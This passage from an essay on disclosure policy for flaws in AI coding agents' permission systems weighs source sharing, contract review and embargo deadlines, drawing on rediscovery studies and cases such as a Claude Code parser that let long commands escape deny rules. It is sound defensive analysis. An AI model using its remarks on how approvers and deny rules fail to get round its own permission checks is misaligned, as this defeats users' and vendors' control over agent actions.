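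In the extended version of Anderson's model, a tool that reads compiled code well pushes λ towards 1. Publication then gives attackers little new information, so even a few extra reviewers make it worthwhile. An AI model that reads source equally well for everyone doesn't change the balance, provided that defenders use it as much as attackers do. The vendor has an advantage because it can run its best models on every change before release, while an attacker can start only afterwards. It loses that advantage if it publishes its code without running those checks.

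Models can't reconstruct code that never leaves the vendor's servers, and Anthropic has moved some of auto mode's checking there. Since 6 November 2026, if a user has turned telemetry off and the server can't check an action, Claude Code prompts the user or refuses the action instead of falling back to its built-in classifier, unless the user changes a setting. Moving the checks may well make the approver harder to attack, but publishing the whole client would no longer show how auto mode decides.

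### Sharing code with a few

Instead of publishing its code or keeping it secret, a vendor can show it to chosen outsiders. In theory, reviewers then get the benefit of the source while attackers don't. If reviewers add *r* hours of testing to the staff's *s*, the attacker's rate of finding flaws falls to *K*/(λ(*s* + *r*) + *o*). The table gives the denominator of each fraction for invented but plausible amounts of testing, with staff testing fixed at 1,000 hours. A higher number means an attacker can expect to search longer before finding a flaw.

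| Arrangement | Source makes searching 3 times faster | Source makes searching 1.2 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, 500 hours by friendly outsiders | 3,500 | 1,700 |
| Closed, plus 200 hours by selected reviewers | 4,100 | 1,940 |
| Open, still 500 hours by outsiders | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Open, 5,000 hours by outsiders | 6,000 | 6,000 |

In this model, sharing permission code with selected reviewers is always better than keeping it secret, and it is better than publishing the code when publication attracts no reviewers. A popular open project does better than selective sharing or secrecy. The model leaves out leaks by reviewers and assumes that the vendor fixes the problems they find.

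The most familiar arrangement is **source review under contract**. The vendor lets a security firm read the permission code for a fixed period, usually on the vendor's premises or computers, and the firm writes a report. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Britain, which Huawei funded, shows what this can involve. From 2010, vetted staff at the centre examined the Chinese company's telecoms equipment and source code. The centre's oversight board, led by British government officials, reported in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because it was difficult to confirm that the code the staff had read was the code running in British networks. The centre still found serious engineering problems, and the board published them.

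A vendor could also supply a **research build**, a version of the agent that records which rule or check decided each action and lets the auditor replace the model or switch off one layer at a time. Outsiders could then trace a failure without reading the whole source. But the research build might differ from the product. Claude Code's two parsers show how easily this could happen. An auditor whose build used the newer parser would have reported that deny rules still applied to long commands, while customers were running the older one. The auditor therefore needs to repeat every finding, good or bad, on the public release.

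For automatic approvers, a vendor can **publish the policy and keep the classifier's prompt private**. OpenAI publishes the default policy of Codex's reviewer. Outsiders can test an approver by submitting actions that its published policy forbids and counting how many it allows, without seeing the exact instructions or the training examples. But when the approver makes a mistake, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt was badly worded, the model misread it or the harness left out a relevant fact. A few reviewers with access to the prompt could find out, and the vendor could change the prompt afterwards.

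All three arrangements depend on a few people. RyotaK and Praetorian's engineer both started from odd behaviour they noticed while using Claude Code. A vendor can't pick such people in advance, and a contract reviewer with two weeks and a list of files may never do the ordinary work that exposes such problems.

The vendor usually chooses those reviewers and may unintentionally weaken the review by preferring a firm that knows the product and gets on with its engineers, or by showing the parts of the code it is proud of. Customers could reduce this problem by choosing the firm themselves, perhaps through an industry group, and letting the reviewers decide which files to read.

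Gag terms can do more damage than either of these. If a reviewer finds a parsing error in one agent and has seen the same error in another, a strict contract may prevent them from warning the second vendor. Since flaws recur across agents, protecting one company's code this way could leave many people exposed. The contract should let reviewers report a shared class of error privately to any affected vendor, without passing on the code.

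## Publishing, withholding or delaying flaw details

A reviewer who privately warns a second vendor about a shared flaw must still decide when to tell everyone else. Ozment (2005) recounts in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that discontent with slow vendors led to public mailing lists for flaw details in the 1990s. People have argued about publishing such details ever since, and much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly vendors repair flaws that nobody else knows about and how soon someone else will find the same flaw.

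### The case for publishing at once

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) argues in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* that keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect users, because attackers can find it themselves and vendors don't spend money on problems their customers can't see. In his view, a flaw harms users far more than it harms the vendor, so the vendor treats it mainly as a public relations problem. Publishing the details makes that problem worse, which gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw.

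Schneier supports publishing full details of flaws, citing how vendors have responded to researchers. By his account, vendors ignored private reports and sometimes threatened to sue. If researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, vendors called it theoretical. Vendors started fixing flaws routinely only after researchers published everything. He accepts that attackers then learn of a flaw at the same time as users, but thinks the benefits usually far outweigh this. Users also need the details to judge their own risk and choose between products.

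He says it is a good idea to give the vendor a head start through a private report, but "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". An auditor who promises never to publish without permission has given up that threat. The incentives he describes also apply to AI agents, because when an agent leaks a customer's password, the customer bears most of the loss.

### Rescorla's case for saying nothing

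In his 2005 journal article *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla asked whether finding security flaws does any measurable good. He imagined a researcher who is the first to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and attack users who are slow to update. *C*pub denotes the harm from those attacks.

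If the researcher says nothing, there may be no attacks at all. But with probability *p* an attacker finds the flaw, uses it privately at a cost of *C*priv, and is eventually noticed. The public attacks then follow as before. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

*p*(*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub, or equivalently *C*priv / *C*pub > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If *p* is 10%, private attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as public ones to justify reporting the flaw. Rescorla thought they probably do less, because few attackers know about a private flaw and heavy use would expose it.

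To estimate *p*, he looked at whether programs run out of flaws. If a program has a limited number and researchers are slowly finding them all, an attacker will probably find any given flaw in time, but if the supply is practically endless, two people will rarely find the same one. He found no clear decline in public records of flaws from 1997 to 2002. The most favourable reading of the data gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years.

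Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, a loss later is better than the same loss now. When he discounted future costs by 3% a year, disclosure was worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker was at least 12% more damaging than discovery by a researcher. He doubted that the difference was that large.

Rescorla deliberately chose several assumptions that favour disclosure, such as that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker. He also admitted that his data were poor, and he left out pressure on vendors, which is Schneier's main argument. His conclusion applies to a researcher who tells nobody, so it does not justify a vendor leaving a reported flaw unfixed. He accepted that disclosure has an immediate benefit if attackers are already using the flaw.

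### The case for a deadline

Coordinated disclosure with a deadline keeps the threat of publication that Schneier describes, but gives users a chance to receive a fix before most attackers know about the flaw. CERT/CC, an American vulnerability coordinator, gave vendors 45 days before publication as early as 2000, so the short deadlines of 2026 have a precedent.

Economists have tried to work out how long to wait before publishing a flaw. Ozment describes a model by Ashish Arora and two colleagues in which neither immediate publication nor secrecy is best for society. Vendors in the model patch too slowly without a deadline, because hurrying costs them money, and the best deadline is shorter than they would like. Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan concluded that no single period suits every flaw, because the right period in their model depends on how hard the flaw is to fix, how dangerous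 it is and who uses the software. They also found that when several vendors share a flaw, no policy can guarantee that all of them will fix it.

Evidence from real flaws supports part of Schneier's argument. According to Ozment, a 2004 study by Arora and colleagues found that immediate publication made vendors patch faster and more likely to patch at all, though it also brought more attacks. In a 2010 study of records from CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database, Arora and other colleagues estimated that publication raised a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. The flaws published early weren't chosen at random, so part of the difference may come from the kind of flaw rather than from publication.

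In 2011, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company to study how disclosure affects attacks. When flaws were disclosed immediately, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more of the target systems, but there were slightly fewer attacks in total. Defenders may also have reacted sooner.

These studies all predate AI models that can find flaws or write attacks. They are still useful for understanding how vendors respond to publicity, since companies probably dislike bad press about as much as they did then. They are much less useful for judging how quickly attackers act now.

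### How often a second person finds the flaw

An embargo works only while nobody else finds the flaw. Rescorla thought it was safe to assume that nobody would. Ozment tested this view by checking which Microsoft security bulletins credited more than one person, then looking for evidence that those people had worked independently. The main figures on independent rediscovery from before AI-driven discovery come from three samples of different sizes, collected in very different ways.

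| Study | Flaws it covers | Share found again |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft flaws with a credited reporter, 2002–2004 | 7.7% of 182 before the patch |
| Herr and colleagues | Mostly high and critical flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, 2009–2017 | 12.7% of 2,679 before the details became public |
| RAND | A private stock of flaws unknown to vendors, 2002–2016 | 0.87% in 90 days, about 5.7% in a year, 40% in 14 years |

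*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it. The rediscovery rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, only 2 of 57 flaws were recorded as having a second finder. But the records are incomplete. Two teams found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, and the project credited only one.

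An earlier version of the study reported higher rates, 15% to 20% within a year according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and colleagues lowered the figures for Chrome and Firefox after checking the records by hand. Some of Chrome's apparent rediscoveries were cases where Google's automatic testing system had reported the same flaw twice.

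The RAND figures reported in CyberScoop are lower partly because RAND, an American research organisation, studied flaws stockpiled for attacks. People who stockpile flaws have a reason to prefer ones that others are unlikely to find. BASIC, a security think tank, objected that RAND's yearly rediscovery rate looked too low and that the study neglected other groups working on the same platforms. RAND's lead researcher, Lillian Ablon, drew no single policy from the numbers. In her slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, she explained that a low rate may mean disclosure protects few people, but that any chance of rediscovery may still be too great a risk.

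All of these rediscovery rates are probably too low, because attackers don't report the flaws they find. Permission flaws may also be rediscovered more often than the average browser flaw. Ozment expected rediscovery when people use similar tools, when the security-critical part of a program is small, and when someone has just described a new class of error. All three conditions hold for coding agents. Wiz and Cato reported closely related flaws in Cursor within about a week of each other.

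### A simple model of an embargo

Suppose that other people find a flaw at a constant rate *r*. The chance that at least one of them finds it during an embargo of *T* days is

1 − exp(−*rT*).

The middle column of the table uses a rediscovery rate of 0.163 a year, which corresponds to a 15% chance of rediscovery within a year, the lower end of Herr and colleagues' first estimate. The last column assumes that AI has made rediscovery ten times faster. Nobody has measured such an increase, so the figures in that column are hypothetical.

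| Embargo | Chance at the old rate | Chance at ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3% | 13% |
| 45 days | 2.0% | 18% |
| 60 days | 2.6% | 23% |
| 90 days | 4% | 33% |

At the old rate, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 removes less than three percentage points of risk, which hardly justifies rushing a fix. At the higher rate, it removes about 20 points. The higher rate also affects Rescorla's inequality. If *p* rises to 90%, disclosure is worthwhile once private attacks do more than a ninth as much damage as public ones. Postponing the loss also has almost no benefit when an attacker needs weeks instead of years to find the flaw.

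Many of the people who rediscover a flaw are other researchers, who will report it, or people who don't realise what they have found. At the higher rediscovery rate, if one rediscoverer in five is an attacker, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw is about 8% over 90 days and 3% over 30 days.

The assumption of a constant rate is also wrong, because more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Herr and colleagues' data came in the first month. For Chrome, second finders had reported 6.9% of flaws within a month, whereas a constant rate that matched the yearly total would predict 0.9%. For Android, the figure was 13.9%, against a prediction of about 2%. Easy flaws are found again almost immediately, and a flaw that has stayed private for two months is probably hard to find. On these figures, even a 30-day deadline leaves users exposed during the most dangerous weeks. Some of this pattern may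 come from the method, because a fast patch ends the period in which a second report can count.

A deadline also doesn't fix the flaw by itself. Suppose the vendor needs 60 days regardless of the deadline. With a 90-day deadline and the higher rediscovery rate, there is a 23% chance that someone else finds the flaw before it is fixed. With a 30-day deadline, any attacker can read about the flaw for the last 30 days before the fix. The shorter deadline helps only if it makes the vendor faster or if users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw. If the vendor finishes in 30 days, the chance of rediscovery before the fix falls to 13%.

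### Why the deadlines became shorter

Project Zero and Anthropic both think flaws are being rediscovered much more often than before, though neither gives a rate. When they announced shorter deadlines in November 2026, Silvanovich wrote that a flaw reported today puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported a year earlier. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months.

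Anthropic's other reason is that models can help write fixes, so a vendor may need less time. Project Zero also had a practical reason. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. A single date for every flaw lets the team and the vendors automate the process.

Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate change could expose users while companies were still improving their processes. They also feared that engineers would fix a flaw with a public deadline before a more serious flaw that had none, and that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over about 14 months.

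Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the Linux kernel's developers go further and treat flaws found with AI as public from the start, on the premise that several researchers tend to find the same flaw within a single day. If each day brought even a 50% chance of rediscovery, someone else would find the flaw during a week-long embargo 99% of the time. The premise comes from experience with one heavily studied program, so it may not hold for a less popular agent.

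#### Severity

Project Zero allows the same time before publishing details of every flaw it reports, while Anthropic allows less time for serious ones. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. A vendor may reasonably leave a minor flaw unfixed, but that doesn't make it harder to find.

Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, suggest that severity and rediscovery are related. Researchers rediscovered 16.9% of flaws in its most serious class, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two classes. If that pattern still holds, the chance of rediscovery alone would justify shorter embargoes for less serious flaws, the reverse of Anthropic's rule. But the risk to users is the chance multiplied by the damage, and a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole computer can easily outweigh several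 that leak a file name.

The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided to send reports of low and medium severity straight to the public issue tracker and handle only the rest privately. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) welcomes this decision, which saves effort for the flaws that need it.

#### Waiting after the patch

In 2021, Project Zero began waiting up to 30 days after a patch before publishing details, so that users had time to install it. It has since dropped that wait. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as a patch appears, because models can compare the old and new code so quickly. On this view, waiting longer keeps information from defenders and creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic has shortened its own wait but still allows 30 days.

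A maintainer's experience in August supports Project Zero. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes fixing a flaw in a web library that could let visitors reach files they shouldn't. Minutes after he made the proposed fix public, his server's logs showed requests with the same pattern. His own AI agents could also find the flaw from only a rough idea of it. The agents' success is stronger evidence than the timing of the requests, which may have been a coincidence because automated scanners constantly try similar requests on web servers.

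Anthropic's wait could still protect people from less capable attackers. Rescorla cites earlier research that found attacks stayed fairly rare while only a description of a flaw was public, and rose sharply once ready-made attack tools appeared. AI narrows the gap between a description and a working attack, but probably hasn't closed it for every flaw.

Linux developers compromise by publishing the fix at once but leaving out of its description how to exploit the flaw. The reporter sends the steps that trigger the flaw only to the maintainers. This approach would suit permission flaws too, as long as other auditors eventually receive the steps and can check the fix.

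### More flaws than anyone can fix

Shorter deadlines work only if somebody has time to write the fix. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues for caution on behalf of Red Hat, which maintains and sells Linux software. She says that AI's speed at finding and exploiting flaws doesn't remove the need for a process that relies on people and trust. Her post appeared on 26 October, before Project Zero and Anthropic announced their changes, but her objection applies to both.

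MuyLinux's Spanish article *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) describes the work that follows the discovery of a possible flaw. Specialists must confirm that the flaw is real, assess its effect, write a dependable fix and tell the people who run the software what to do. AI tools now find possible flaws faster than teams can do this work. The article argues that maintainers, distributors and operators all need clear information and enough time, though it doesn't defend any particular number of days.

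Anthropic's backlog suggests the worry is justified. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that some serious flaws have already remained unfixed past a 90-day deadline, three times as long as the new one. Anthropic doesn't say how many there are or why the fixes are late. Some maintainers may lack time, and others may have judged the flaws less urgent than Anthropic did.

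If researchers report 20 flaws a month to a team that can fix 12, the backlog grows by eight a month whatever the disclosure deadline. A shorter deadline changes which flaws the team fixes first and how many become public before they are fixed, but it increases the number of fixes only if the vendor hires people, automates the work or neglects something else. Arora and colleagues' evidence about patch speed comes from a time when vendors received far fewer reports, so it can't show how much spare capacity vendors have now.

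Finders can take on some of the work. Anthropic says it will include a patch or another way to reduce the danger with its reports where it can, and will agree on a pace with maintainers before reporting many flaws to one project. It also doesn't apply the new deadlines to findings that no person has reviewed. That is sensible, because an automatically generated report may take the maintainer longer to handle than it took the finder to produce.

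But embargoes also create work. A developer who fixes a flaw in private must keep separate code, answer messages and coordinate a date. In Linux, a private fix also misses the automatic tests and reviews that public fixes get. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the hard part is now working out which reports are real. Maintainers and attackers can run the same models, so confidentiality protects less than it did. He thinks attackers probably have the same trouble sorting real flaws from false ones, which is one reason to doubt that every rediscovery quickly becomes an attack.

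The burden on unpaid maintainers is a good reason to limit the number of reports and to handle minor flaws in public. It does less to justify a large AI company taking three months to fix one serious flaw, because the company has paid engineers and sells an agent that can help them write and test the fix.

### Choosing a policy for permission flaws

Short embargoes suit coding agents better than most software. Rescorla himself observed that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive, because fewer machines would still be vulnerable when attackers learned of the flaw. Anthropic releases new versions of Claude Code often enough to deliver an urgent fix in much less than 90 days. For a rule matcher that misreads one kind of command, 30 days from the report seems a reasonable starting point, with a few more days if retesting finds related cases.

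A long embargo doesn't help users who pin an old version unless someone warns them to update. An advisory on the day of the fix provides that warning, and the auditor can withhold the exact steps of the exploit for a while to give users time to update.

When an automatic approver runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can fix a flaw for every customer at once, and attackers get no patch to study. Quick publication then adds little immediate protection. Customers still need to know how long the approver was failing, since they may have to look for damage done before the fix. Once the vendor and the auditor agree that the fix works, they have little reason to delay telling them.

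Longer embargoes make more sense when many products share a design flaw, because the first vendor's fix can expose the others, as *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) also points out. In the GhostApproval case, Google fixed Antigravity 85 days after Wiz's report and Amazon fixed its tool after 83, so a 90-day deadline would have just covered both. With a 30-day deadline, Wiz would have published while all six tools were still open to the attack, unless the earlier date had made the vendors work faster.

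Each extra vendor also makes a leak more likely. If each of seven vendors independently has a 2% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. The auditor should therefore agree in advance on what happens if the details leak. Red Hat publishes immediately after a leak, so that customers know about the risk. A longer delay before publication still needs a fixed limit, perhaps 90 days.

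When a vendor refuses a report, nobody is writing a fix, so the usual reason for an embargo is gone and waiting only gives other people time to find the flaw. The auditor should first try a different contact, which worked for Cato with Cursor. If the vendor still refuses, publication is the only way to protect users, and Schneier's argument about public pressure fully applies.

The notice should then give users a way to protect themselves, such as running the agent in a separate virtual machine or turning off a feature. In Rescorla's terms, publishing without a fix or a mitigation adds the harm from public attacks and gives users no way to reduce it. An auditor who knows of no mitigation faces a harder choice. It may be best to describe the broken promise and its effect, leave out the steps that trigger it, and tell people not to use the agent on untrusted projects until the vendor changes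 its mind.
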